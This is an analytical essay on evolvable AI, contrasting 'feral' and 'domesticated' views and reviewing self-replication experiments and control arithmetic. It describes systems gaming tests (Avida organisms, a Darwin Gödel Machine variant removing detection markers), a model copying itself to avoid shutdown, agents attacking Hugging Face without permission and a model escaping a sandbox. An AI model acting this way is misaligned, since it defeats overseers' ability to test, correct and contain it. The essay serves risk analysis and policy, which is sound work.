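Hendrycks proposes designing AI agents' motivations carefully, restricting what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. Müller and colleagues give priority to controlling AI reproduction. According to the HUN-REN release, they want it to stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete", because weaker control will favour the systems best at evading it.

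Suppose a million unwanted copies of an agent are running on the internet, and 100 of them are good at hiding. Each scan deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the ones that hide. After three scans, about 13 copies are left, and nearly all of them are good at hiding. If they multiply back to a million, the next scan will delete only about half of them.

This is a real problem, but imperfect control is still useful. Three scans removed all but about 13 of a million copies, and a different method might catch those before they multiply. Doctors similarly treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because few bacteria can resist them all.

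Absolute control is also no longer possible for models that anyone can download. It might be possible for the most capable future models, which need vast data centres, but the government or company that decided which AI systems could be copied, and by whom, would have great power over everyone else. That might be worth accepting if the danger is as grave as Müller and colleagues believe, but people could lose their position to whoever controlled the copying, even if no AI escaped.

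In their reply to Boudry, they defend acting now by appealing to the precautionary principle. They also mention tests in which AI systems have already copied themselves. They compare the present with the years before COVID-19, when scientists already knew how a new virus could reach people, and stricter rules could have made this less likely. But under the version of the principle they quote, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, uncertainty is no reason to postpone *cost-effective* measures. This easily justifies tests and record-keeping, which are cheap, but complete control over copying would need a stronger argument.

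In July 2026, two researchers in India proposed measures of the cheaper kind. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but argue that regulators can't enforce it until they can measure when a system has become evolvable. They would have assessors look at the whole system around a model and ask about five properties:

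- whether it can copy itself or start new instances without people
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- whether it can vary, for instance by rewriting or retraining itself
- what selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success in avoiding detection
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to record each system's ancestry. The records would cover merged models and adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, because Müller and colleagues regard both as a kind of genetic material. Developers could release an agent only if it couldn't obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and had passed shutdown tests set in advance. Each variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke.

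These rules are sensible, but most of them are prohibitions, and a threshold needs a number. Epidemiologists use a suitable one, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. The equivalent for AI would be the average number of working copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. The population grows if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one. At 0.95, a single escaped copy leads to about 20 copies in total, including itself, while at 0.5 it leads to only two. Each extra copy could produce a variant that pushes the number above one, so a safe limit would have to be well below one.

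## The view that AI is bred and can be kept under control

People have kept control of the dogs, cattle and wheat they breed. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich argue that AI is in the same position. They accept Hendrycks's premise that AI systems can evolve, but because poodles evolved too, they think evolution alone doesn't show that AI systems will become selfish.

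### More and less Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich rely on a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as a matter of degree. He places every evolving population in a "Darwinian space," where each dimension measures one way a population can resemble the clearest cases of natural selection.

One dimension is the fidelity of copying. If copies hardly resemble their originals, a useful trait is lost in the next round. A fierce fire, for example, doesn't pass its fierceness on to the fires it starts. If every copy is perfect, no new traits appear. Most computer viruses are near this second extreme because they don't mutate, although some spread faster than others.

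Another dimension is how much a member's success depends on its own characteristics. If hail destroys half of a barley field at random, the surviving plants supply all of next year's seed, but the barley doesn't become hardier. (In the Price equation, the covariance of hardiness and copying is zero.) Similarly, a chatbot that comes with every new phone spreads because of a deal between two companies, whether or not it is any good.

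Boudry and Friederich treat direction as the most important dimension. It is the extent to which intelligent agents plan the changes and choose which ones to keep. A mutation in wild barley happens by accident and spreads if it helps the barley. An engineer who changes an aircraft's wing can partly predict the effect, and keeps the change only if the aircraft flies better.

Critics accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". To show that AI evolves, he uses a broad meaning that includes dog breeding. He then predicts that AI will be selfish because natural selection has usually produced selfishness, but that generalization comes from cases where nobody chose which organisms would breed. This criticism is right, so Hendrycks needs a separate argument that people will choose AIs badly or lose the power to choose.

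Boudry and Friederich are less convincing when they suggest that natural selection weakens as developers borrow from one another and lines of descent become tangled. Bacteria take up genes from one another and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. A population can differ from the textbook case of natural selection and still evolve quickly in a direction people dislike.

### Breeding for docility

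Dog breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from mating, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Cattle descend from the aurochs, which Julius Caesar described as sparing neither man nor beast. Selection can also produce tameness fast. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for friendliness to people. His colleague Lyudmila Trut later reported that 18% of pups in the tenth generation belonged to the tamest class, which sought out human company much as dogs do, and 35% in the twentieth. (The first foxes came from fur farms, so they were not entirely wild.)

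Boudry and Friederich define domestication by control of reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, while AI systems are fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that everything depends on the selection pressures and who controls reproduction.

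Controlling how a breed reproduces doesn't make it safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while deciding every time which ones to copy. Boudry and Friederich say this themselves. They claim that AI will tend to have the traits its breeders want, which is little comfort to anyone the breeders want to harm.

Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition between companies must make AI more dangerous. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments enforce standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt it. But plane crashes make the news, and investigators can usually establish the cause. If an AI system gives slightly self-serving financial advice to a million people, there may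 be no single event to investigate. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors because people use it for so many things and understand its workings so poorly.

Boudry responds to the worry that AI has many breeders, some of them criminals, by noting that dogs and crops had thousands of breeders too. He argues that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one dangerous type. This is a good point about traits that only some breeders want, but it doesn't cover traits that help with many different aims. For example, a spammer, a fraudster and a propagandist want different things from an AI agent, but all three would prefer one that gets past filters.

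Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems might become selfish and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. This could be a grave danger to human societies. Boudry has since called it plausible that someone will eventually release such systems, by accident or on purpose. The argument that AI can be kept under control therefore depends on people keeping control of copying, and it matters how good that control has to be.

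### How many copies people have to remove

Take the earlier example of a variant that leaves 1.1 copies for every copy that an ordinary system leaves. This time, developers delete the copies they find instead of retraining them. If they delete a fraction *r* of the variant's copies each round, then

ratio of variant to ordinary systems after a round = 1.1 × (1 − *r*) × ratio before it

The ratio falls if *r* is more than 1/11, or about 9%, which is the same break-even point as for retraining.

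| Variant copies deleted each round | Ratio multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.045 | Doubles in about 16 rounds |
| 9.1% | 1.00 | Stays the same |
| 20% | 0.88 | Halves in about 5 rounds |
| 50% | 0.55 | Halves in just over 1 round |

So developers could miss four out of five copies and still keep the variant from becoming more common. However, the share they have to delete rises with the variant's advantage. If the variant leaves *w* copies for each copy an ordinary system leaves, developers have to delete more than 1 − 1/*w* of them. That is half when *w* is 2 and 90% when *w* is 10. The larger advantage is a more realistic worry for a program that copies itself over the internet.

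The calculation also assumes that developers can recognize the variant. If they check only half of the copies, their test has to catch more than 18% of the variants it examines. It will also flag some ordinary systems by mistake. If it leads them to delete a fraction *f* of those, the ratio is multiplied each round by

1.1 × (1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

Suppose 100 of 10,000 systems are the variant, and the test flags 20% of the variants and 5% of the rest. Developers then delete 20 variants and 495 ordinary systems, or nearly 25 ordinary systems for each variant. The variant declines by about 7% a round relative to the others, but a company that finds the deletions too expensive will be tempted to make the test less strict. If the variant is so well disguised that the test flags both kinds equally often, *r* equals *f*, and the variant spreads as fast as it would without testing.

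Disguise can also evolve, because deletion is seldom the only selection happening. A breeder who removes every animal with a visible fault also selects for animals whose fault doesn't show. Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders pursue a goal, from unconscious selection, in which traits accumulate without anyone intending them. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"*, a 2026 paper on Darwin's work, notes that he thought natural selection inevitably operates even in settings that people have created.

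### Organisms that played dead

The computer scientist Charles Ofria ran into this problem with digital organisms, self-copying programs like those in Tierra. He helped create Avida, a platform for studying them. Avida's organisms copy their own code with occasional mutations, and some copy themselves faster than others. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) therefore calls them an instance of Darwinian evolution rather than a simulation of it.

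*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes Ofria's experiment. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, without faster copying confusing the results. So he set the system to pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

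Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop copying themselves, so they looked harmless in the test and sped up once they were back in the main population.

He then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

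More tests would have helped, but only up to a point. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability *p* on each occasion. Its chance of behaving well in *k* tests and then performing the task afterwards is

*p* × (1 − *p*)ᵏ

This is highest when *p* = 1/(*k* + 1). With one test, the most successful organisms perform the task half the time. With 99 tests, they perform it one time in 100, and still have a 37% chance of passing all the tests. More testing therefore makes the behaviour rarer but doesn't eliminate it. This helps if each occurrence does a little harm, but helps much less if a single occurrence could be a disaster.

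Ofria eventually solved the problem by monitoring organisms in the main population instead of relying on a test. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent and deleted any organism as soon as it copied itself faster than its ancestors. The ancestry records that Rana and Singh propose for AI agents would make similar checks possible.

This case weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's arguments. They argue that it is nearly circular to object that an intelligent AI system might hide its selfishness from its breeders, because the system would already have to be selfish to want to hide it. They add that a Darwinian version of the objection would require deception to build up over many generations without the designers noticing, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. Ofria's organisms had no desires or understanding. They evolved to hide because fast copying was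 an advantage in the main environment and the test penalized only what it could detect.

The comparison with AI holds where those two pressures exist together, for example if customers favour agents that cut corners and developers withdraw only the agents they catch. It fails in other respects. Avida's organisms copied themselves, while companies so far do nearly all the copying of AI models. Developers can also vary their tests and study a model's internal workings, which they only partly understand. But Ofria could pause his whole world and trace every ancestor in it, and nobody can do that for a model that anyone can download.

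### The exchange in *PNAS*

Boudry condensed his criticism of "Evolvable AI" into a letter to *PNAS*, *Domesticated, not feral*, and Müller and colleagues answered on 2 July 2026. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be very dangerous. Boudry's complaint was that they had overstated how close it is. He responded to their answer soon afterwards in *What Does AI Want?*

Müller and colleagues begin by arguing that, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They find it alarming that their own intuition agrees with Hendrycks's. Boudry objects that the precautionary principle counts the risks of a technology but ignores the harm of doing without it. He writes that Denmark, Britain and other countries restricted the AstraZeneca vaccine during the pandemic over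 rare blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

Precaution doesn't answer Boudry's letter, because it can justify acting before a danger is close without showing how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues' agreement with Hendrycks adds little independent support, because they draw on his argument. They are right that nobody should be confident about timing when AI companies disclose so little, but that counts against their alarm as much as Boudry's calm. In practice the two sides are closer than they sound, since Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

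Their stronger point is that breeders who can judge a system only by its behaviour may miss rare disasters. Boudry concedes that this is "probably true, and not without risk", but points out that dog breeders also knew nothing about genes. The history of breeding is less reassuring than he suggests. The Lenape potato was bred to make good crisps, but it turned out to contain too much of a natural toxin, and American growers withdrew it in 1970, three years after its release. They could withdraw it in time because the harm was mild and a potato takes a season to grow.

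AI makes both the testing and the recall harder. To be 95% sure that a model fails less than once in a million tasks, a company needs about three million tests in a row without a failure, and the tests have to resemble real use. Bad behavior in one dog is limited to that dog, but a fault in an AI model is present in every copy, and customers can run millions of tasks in a day. This reply therefore answers Boudry's claim that domestication keeps people safe, but has no bearing on his claim that AI is still domesticated.

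Müller and colleagues also say that usefulness trades off against control, but they barely develop the point. Boudry answered their related, earlier argument about breeding AI for cognitive ability by pointing out that people have bred chess programs for decades, and that these now beat every grandmaster without being any harder to control. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks intelligence brings a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent is useful because it can send emails, spend money and run code, and it is most useful when nobody has to approve each step.

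Suppose an office manager needs a minute to check each of the 200 actions her agent takes in a day. Checking them all would take more than three hours, so she checks one in 20. If developers checked for the variant in the earlier example at the same rate, they would find at most 5% of its copies each round, below the 9% they need. So the trade-off is real, but it comes more from the time supervision takes than from intelligence. It would weaken if supervision took less time or if customers insisted on obedience, and most customers have little use for an agent that ignores instructions.

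The sharpest disagreement is about deception. Boudry argues that a model that seems to deceive is continuing a story based on patterns in its training data, just as it will declare its love in a romance. In his view, real deception serves the deceiver's interests, and a language model has none because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training, and that this leverage could help the system gain further abilities, including self-replication.

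They are right that the harm doesn't depend on the origin. If a model imitates an honest assistant during testing and a dishonest one afterwards, its developers will choose badly regardless of what, if anything, the model wants. Boudry's claim about copies is also doubtful. Developers keep and release the models that pass their tests, so a tendency to look honest to testers affects which models get copied, as it did in Avida. But he is right that deceptive behaviour in a trained model is not evidence that AI has begun to evolve out of control.

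Boudry wrote that AI systems don't want anything beyond what people have programmed into them, and would sit idle forever if nobody asked them anything. Readers of his post brought up the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents were working on a task from OpenAI, so the attack doesn't contradict his claim that AI systems would sit idle if left alone. But it seems to weaken his claim about what they want, because nobody had programmed the agents to break into another company.

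Only the reply by Müller and colleagues directly addresses how close the danger is. They cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves, though they admit that evolution did not produce this ability. Such tests are the right kind of evidence, but their strength depends on what the systems had to do and how much help they had.

The last dispute is over their phrase "Wuhan moment". Boudry had objected that the COVID virus, unlike any AI, came from a lineage with a very long history of evolution in the wild. They reply that he misunderstood their comparison, which was about regulating known routes of infection before a disaster. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route, and says that even a ban on wildlife markets would only have lowered the risk. He is probably right about the history, but a risk that large is well worth lowering. If nobody can predict which self-replicating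 program will cause trouble, that is also a reason to prevent the release of any.

### Crops and animals that went feral

Breeders sometimes lose control of what they breed. Gering and colleagues report that researchers have found genes from 23 of the 25 most important domesticated plants in wild populations. Domestication makes many species less fit for life in the wild, but escaped populations can adapt, and not always by reversing the changes breeders made.

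Rice is the best-studied case. Farmers bred it to keep its grain on the stalk, largely through a change in a gene called *sh4*. Weedy rice in the United States descends from farmed rice and scatters its seed again, yet it still carries the farmers' version of *sh4*. Two groups of weedy rice regained the trait separately, through changes in other parts of the genome. If AI systems went feral, a behaviour that developers had trained out could return through a mechanism they had never seen. Checking that the original correction was still in place wouldn't reveal it.

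California wild radish, a hybrid of the farmed radish and a weed, has displaced both of its parents. Its fruits are heavier than either parent's, and it outperformed both in three experimental gardens. Gering and colleagues suspect that traits bred for production, such as fast growth and high fertility, often help escaped populations get established. Müller and colleagues argue that AI differs from cows because milk yield doesn't help a cow escape. But some traits farmers select for do help, so breeding for useful traits was never as safe as their contrast implies, and people still kept control.

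Other evidence favours Boudry. Domestication has shrunk the brains of many animals, and most feral populations studied have not regained the lost volume. Dingoes, which have been feral for at least 3,000 years, are an exception. Feral roosters are warier and more aggressive than domestic ones, but still recognizably chickens. An escaped AI system would probably also keep much of its training at first. The comparison is weaker over longer periods, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can retrain it within days, and animals cannot be changed that quickly. Feral animals also had a great advantage over any present AI, because they could find their own food, whereas a model needs a computer, and nearly every computer has an owner.

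Boudry expects a fight against feral AI to resemble the one against computer viruses, in which attackers and defenders have kept adapting for decades without either side winning permanently. Australia's fight against rabbits is one example of such a contest. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus among an estimated 600 million rabbits. The first outbreaks killed more than 99% of the rabbits they infected, and within two years the population had fallen to about 100 million. But milder strains of the virus spread better because their hosts lived longer, and the surviving rabbits bred resistant young. By 1991 the population had recovered to 200 to 300 million. The rabbits did enormous damage to farmland but never came close to displacing people.

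Boudry also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely wipe out their prey. He admits one exception in a footnote, that humans drove many large animals to extinction. This is the most important case for his argument, because it is the only one in which one side was far more intelligent than the other. Also, a parasite that kills off its only host dies with it, but humans had other food and survived the loss of the mammoths.

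He answers that mammoths had no clever allies, whereas people would have domesticated AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. These allies would start with a large advantage, since they could openly use nearly all the world's data centres, while an escaped system would have to steal computing time and hide. But the domesticated systems would come from the same few companies as the escaped ones and might share much of their training, so a rare fault that let one model escape might also be present in the models hunting it.

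## Whether AI can copy itself and evolve without people

People would need Boudry's domesticated AI hunters only if some AI system could escape and keep going without its owners. Researchers have begun to test whether any system can. Their results are easy to misread, because "self-replication" can refer to four quite different abilities:

- copying the files that make up an AI system and starting the copy
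- keeping copies running on computers obtained without help
- passing on useful changes, so that later copies do better than earlier ones
- making the chips and electricity that copies need

Computer viruses have spread for decades with little more than the ability to copy themselves onto other people's machines. A system that could also pass on improvements might evolve in the ecosystem scenario, but it would still stop if people shut down the power stations. Only a system with all four abilities could keep running and evolving without people.

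### Copying itself when told to

Copying a model's weights is easy when a person specifies which files to move. It is harder for an AI system to work out what it consists of, transfer everything it needs and start a working copy without step-by-step instructions. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave this task to 32 systems, each built around a different language model. Each system had ten tries, and 11 of the 32 systems replicated themselves.

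Success rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. These rates are rough because each model had only ten tries. The results are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45% for the smaller model and from 35% to 93% for the larger one.

The systems copied themselves because the researchers told them to. Each system copied itself onto a test device it could already access, and nobody was trying to stop it. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about whether the systems can copy themselves, but very little about whether they can gain access to computers.

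Pan and colleagues mainly used models that anyone can download. A program that relies on one of OpenAI's closed models could also copy itself, but the copy would send its requests to OpenAI's servers and would stop working if OpenAI shut those servers down. A closed model would have to steal its own weights before it could replicate fully.

In a further experiment, a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down. In some trials it copied itself before it could be shut down, without being told to. Müller and colleagues accurately cite this as replication "without explicit prompting", but the researchers had designed the situation to give the system a reason to copy itself. The experiment shows that a system may treat copying as a step towards another goal, which is worrying, but it does not show that systems copy themselves in everyday use.

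### Finding computers and staying on them

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides replication into smaller tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of them, which cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computers, starting a copy and keeping it running. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

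A system on the loose would have to do all these things in a row. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, its chance of completing the sequence would be

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 13%

The five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new computers and stay there.

UK AISI ran the tests in a sealed environment, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible. It thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. It also says that a model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them. Such tests are therefore better at showing that a system is safe than that it is dangerous. Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so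 these results are much less reassuring about current ones.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told agents to break into another computer on a test network and install a working copy of a model there. Some agents refused. The published success rates exclude those attempts, so the last column below gives rates that include them.

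| Model | Released | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring a model's capabilities, but less sense for predicting its behavior, since GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. Refusals give little protection with downloadable models, though, because anyone can retrain those to comply.

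The Claude and GPT models in the table had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is closer to installing software than to reproducing. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, and the best one, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33% of the attempts it didn't refuse.

Each target computer had one easily exploited weakness, put there deliberately, and no further defences. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared such environments to "soft jelly" and said that an attacker who sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be easy to notice. This objection is fair for large models but weaker for small ones, which have much less data to send.

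Copies could also make further copies. In one run, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model spread to three more computers on different continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The researchers had rented the computers and set each one up as the next target. One run isn't enough to establish how often such a chain would succeed. In a more controlled version with a larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in 1,000 would get through all three steps.

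A real replicator could try many times, but for its numbers to grow, each copy would need about 17 tries at a 6% success rate, or just over three at 33%, before somebody removed it. On the test network, the researchers supplied the next target, so each try took little effort. On the internet, most tries would fail, and every failure would give someone another chance to notice. Nobody has good estimates of the success rate or the number of tries a copy would get outside the laboratory, so the laboratory success rates aren't enough to tell whether a population of copies would grow or die out.

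### Small models on household devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether small models could spread across rarely monitored devices, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. One model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

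More capable models, starting with GLM-5.2, completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small replicators might be possible soon afterwards. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the simplified tests left out some security measures and none of the experiments showed replication through commercial data centres.

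Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, reports that an outside expert, a Georgia Tech professor, objected that the network was only an emulation with a trivial obstacle and considered "self-replicating" a misnomer. The forecast also assumes that small models will improve at combining steps, which was their weakest skill, as fast as they have improved in general.

Still, household devices weaken one reassuring argument about feral AI, that it would have to run on computers whose owners could notice it. Someone who would notice a stranger's program on a rented server within a day may never check their television box. People also buy these devices, plug them in and replace them when they break, so they would be maintaining a replicator's hardware for it.

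Such a replicator would probably spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect its numbers to take days to double. At three days per doubling, one copy would become a million in about two months if nobody removed any. The Slammer worm of 2003, which was ordinary malware, doubled roughly every 8.5 seconds at first. Two months would give people enough time to respond if they had noticed the threat, although there would be no central computer to switch off. For now, such a replicator looks like a new kind of pest, because a small model running on an oven's computer can't do very much.

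### Unsanctioned action in 2026

The tests mostly measured ability, because researchers had told the agents what to do. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are better evidence about inclination, since nobody had asked for the attack. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* mentions that they left notes for other agents, but doesn't report that any of them copied its model onto an outside computer. The attack involved many agents, but that isn't evidence of self-replication, because a company had started them for its own test.

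Air and colleagues describe a second incident, in which a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found real security flaws and escaped a sealed test environment. They state that the incident involved no transfer of weights or replication. Futurism reports that the model then sent a message to a researcher's phone.

Both incidents involved skills an AI would need to copy itself, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that agents may use them without permission. That makes self-replication outside a test more plausible, but neither incident is an example of it. In May 2026, O'Reilly said he knew of no case outside the laboratory in which a language model had spread by copying itself from machine to machine.

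### Why perfect copies don't evolve

Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model which copies its own weight file can't evolve, however widely it spreads, because the copies are exact. He looked for other ways a language model might reproduce.

In Hintze's simplest experiment, a very small model only writes out a program that trains a new model to write out the same program. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out in the 1940s that a self-reproducing machine could use a description of itself both as instructions for building its offspring and as something to copy into it, and Hintze's program serves both purposes.

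A language model chooses each character partly by chance, so it sometimes makes mistakes. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring texts were exact copies. The rest contained errors, and none of them worked, because changing almost any character in a program breaks it. Hintze then added comments, which are notes in a program that the computer ignores. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and the offspring still worked. All 20 of its offspring had the same error, and so did all 20 in the next generation. These tiny models therefore had variation and inheritance, and when Hintze added selection, they improved at narrow tasks.

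The tiny models have about a million parameters, and the method gets much harder for larger ones. Hintze also had a model with 600 million parameters teach a new one. The new model learned the replication text almost exactly but only part of its parent's knowledge, and the process took days of computing. The smallest model that could write a replicator was 45 times as large as the 600-million-parameter model. Hintze concludes that reproducing by teaching still takes too much computing for capable models.

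He also found a reason why evolution might stop by itself. Most copying errors are harmful, so selection favours accuracy. Organisms can never copy their genes perfectly, but a language model can lower its error rate to zero, after which it no longer changes.

His argument about exact copies is right about the weights, but an AI agent also has prompts, notes and code, which is why Rana and Singh want assessors to ask whether these pass to later versions. In Anthropic's tests, copies of a small Qwen model improved without any change to their weights by reading notes that earlier copies had left. Digital Trends reports that their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation.

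A population of agents with identical weights and different notes could thus meet all three conditions for natural selection if those with better notes made more copies of themselves. The test showed only that useful notes can pass from one generation to the next. Its agents didn't have to compete to reproduce.

Hintze also mentions a method he didn't test, in which a model copies its weights exactly and then trains the copy a little further on material that it inherits and changes. This would avoid having to teach a new model from scratch while still allowing the weights to vary. If it worked, it would remove the main obstacle he found.

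### Evolution under human selection

AI systems already evolve where people want them to. In evolutionary search, a language model proposes changes to a program or prompt, a computer tests each version, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. The simulated market that produced the "silent calculator" prompts worked much the same way.

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents in this way. Its developers reported in 2025 that 80 rounds raised the score on one set of programming problems from 20% to 50%. The language model stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from better code around it. People supplied the computers and decided when to stop.

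In a side experiment, the developers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming that they had run tests. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the developers used to detect false claims. This resembles Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved to behave well only when he was testing them. The experiment also shows that evolutionary search can produce a way to defeat a test within dozens of rounds, even with people watching.

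AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses the company's Gemini models to write programs. One program it found shortened Gemini's own training by 1%. This feedback is real but weak, since it would take 69 improvements of that size in a row to halve the training time.

Hintze points out that in systems like these, the language model supplies the variation, but an outside program does the copying and selecting. These systems show that AI can produce useful changes that later versions inherit, but not that it can do so without people, because people still decide what counts as useful.

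### How much AI research AI does

The more of this work AI does, the smaller the human part becomes. Hintze's own study is an example. He writes that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all the code and ran every experiment, while he gave it instructions, reviewed the code and checked the results. (When he asked the same model through another channel to write a self-replicating program, its provider's content filter blocked the request.)

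In an Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 researched, without people, how a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. The copies reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. But the copies had used small models, and when Anthropic tried their best method on one of its commercial models, the gain disappeared.

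This is a good result on a task with an automatic score. Such tasks suit AI because it can try many ideas and see at once which ones work. Much of research consists of judging which problems matter and whether a result means anything, and these judgments have no such score.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic notes that the estimate relies on ratings by its own models. Anthropic had earlier said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. The share of code can be higher because a programmer who tells Claude what to write is still leading the work.

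OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said that people still set the research priorities and had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

These companies sell AI, and nobody outside them has checked their figures thoroughly. If the figures are accurate, they fit the breeder scenario, except that AI is doing a growing share of the breeder's work. People still choose the aims and approve the results. They would lose that control if they kept approving results they no longer understood, and figures for the share of work AI leads don't measure whether people understand the results.

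### Chips, electricity and repair

The British geneticist Walter Bodmer (2022) argues in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* that computers can't evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. Without self-reproduction, he writes, computers "can never be an existential threat to humans", unless they set off a nuclear explosion by accident. He recalls a meeting at which three eminent scientists, including the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans.

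The tests of self-replication fall far short of Bodmer's standard, because every copy ran on a computer that people had built and supplied with electricity. Even an AI system that filled every computer in the world could not make another computer by copying itself.

Computer chips are among the hardest things that people make. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Each machine has roughly 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. The factories that use them cost billions of dollars and need very pure water, specialized chemicals and steady power. Much of the work inside is already automated, but engineers install, troubleshoot and repair the machines.

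Engineers who study self-replicating factories use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts that a factory can make. Even a factory that could make 99% of a machine's 100,000 parts would have to get the other 1,000 from somewhere else, and the machine won't work without them. The people who supplied those parts could stop production if they knew which ones mattered and agreed to withhold them.

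Existing chips would keep running for a while. Meta reported in 2024 that during 54 days of training a model on about 16,000 AI chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work more than 200 times. If each fault had permanently destroyed one chip, about 9% of the chips would fail in a year, and half would be gone in seven to eight years. Many faults are temporary, so the chips might last longer, but the cooling and the network would need repairs too.

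Without people, the power supply would fail long before the chips wore out. Gas and coal stations need regular deliveries of fuel, and grid operators have to balance supply and demand from moment to moment. Solar panels need no fuel and can work for decades, but the electronics that connect them usually wear out earlier. So people could stop a population of AI systems quickly by cutting the power, or slowly by refusing to make chips. Either would also hurt the people who depend on the same electricity and computers.

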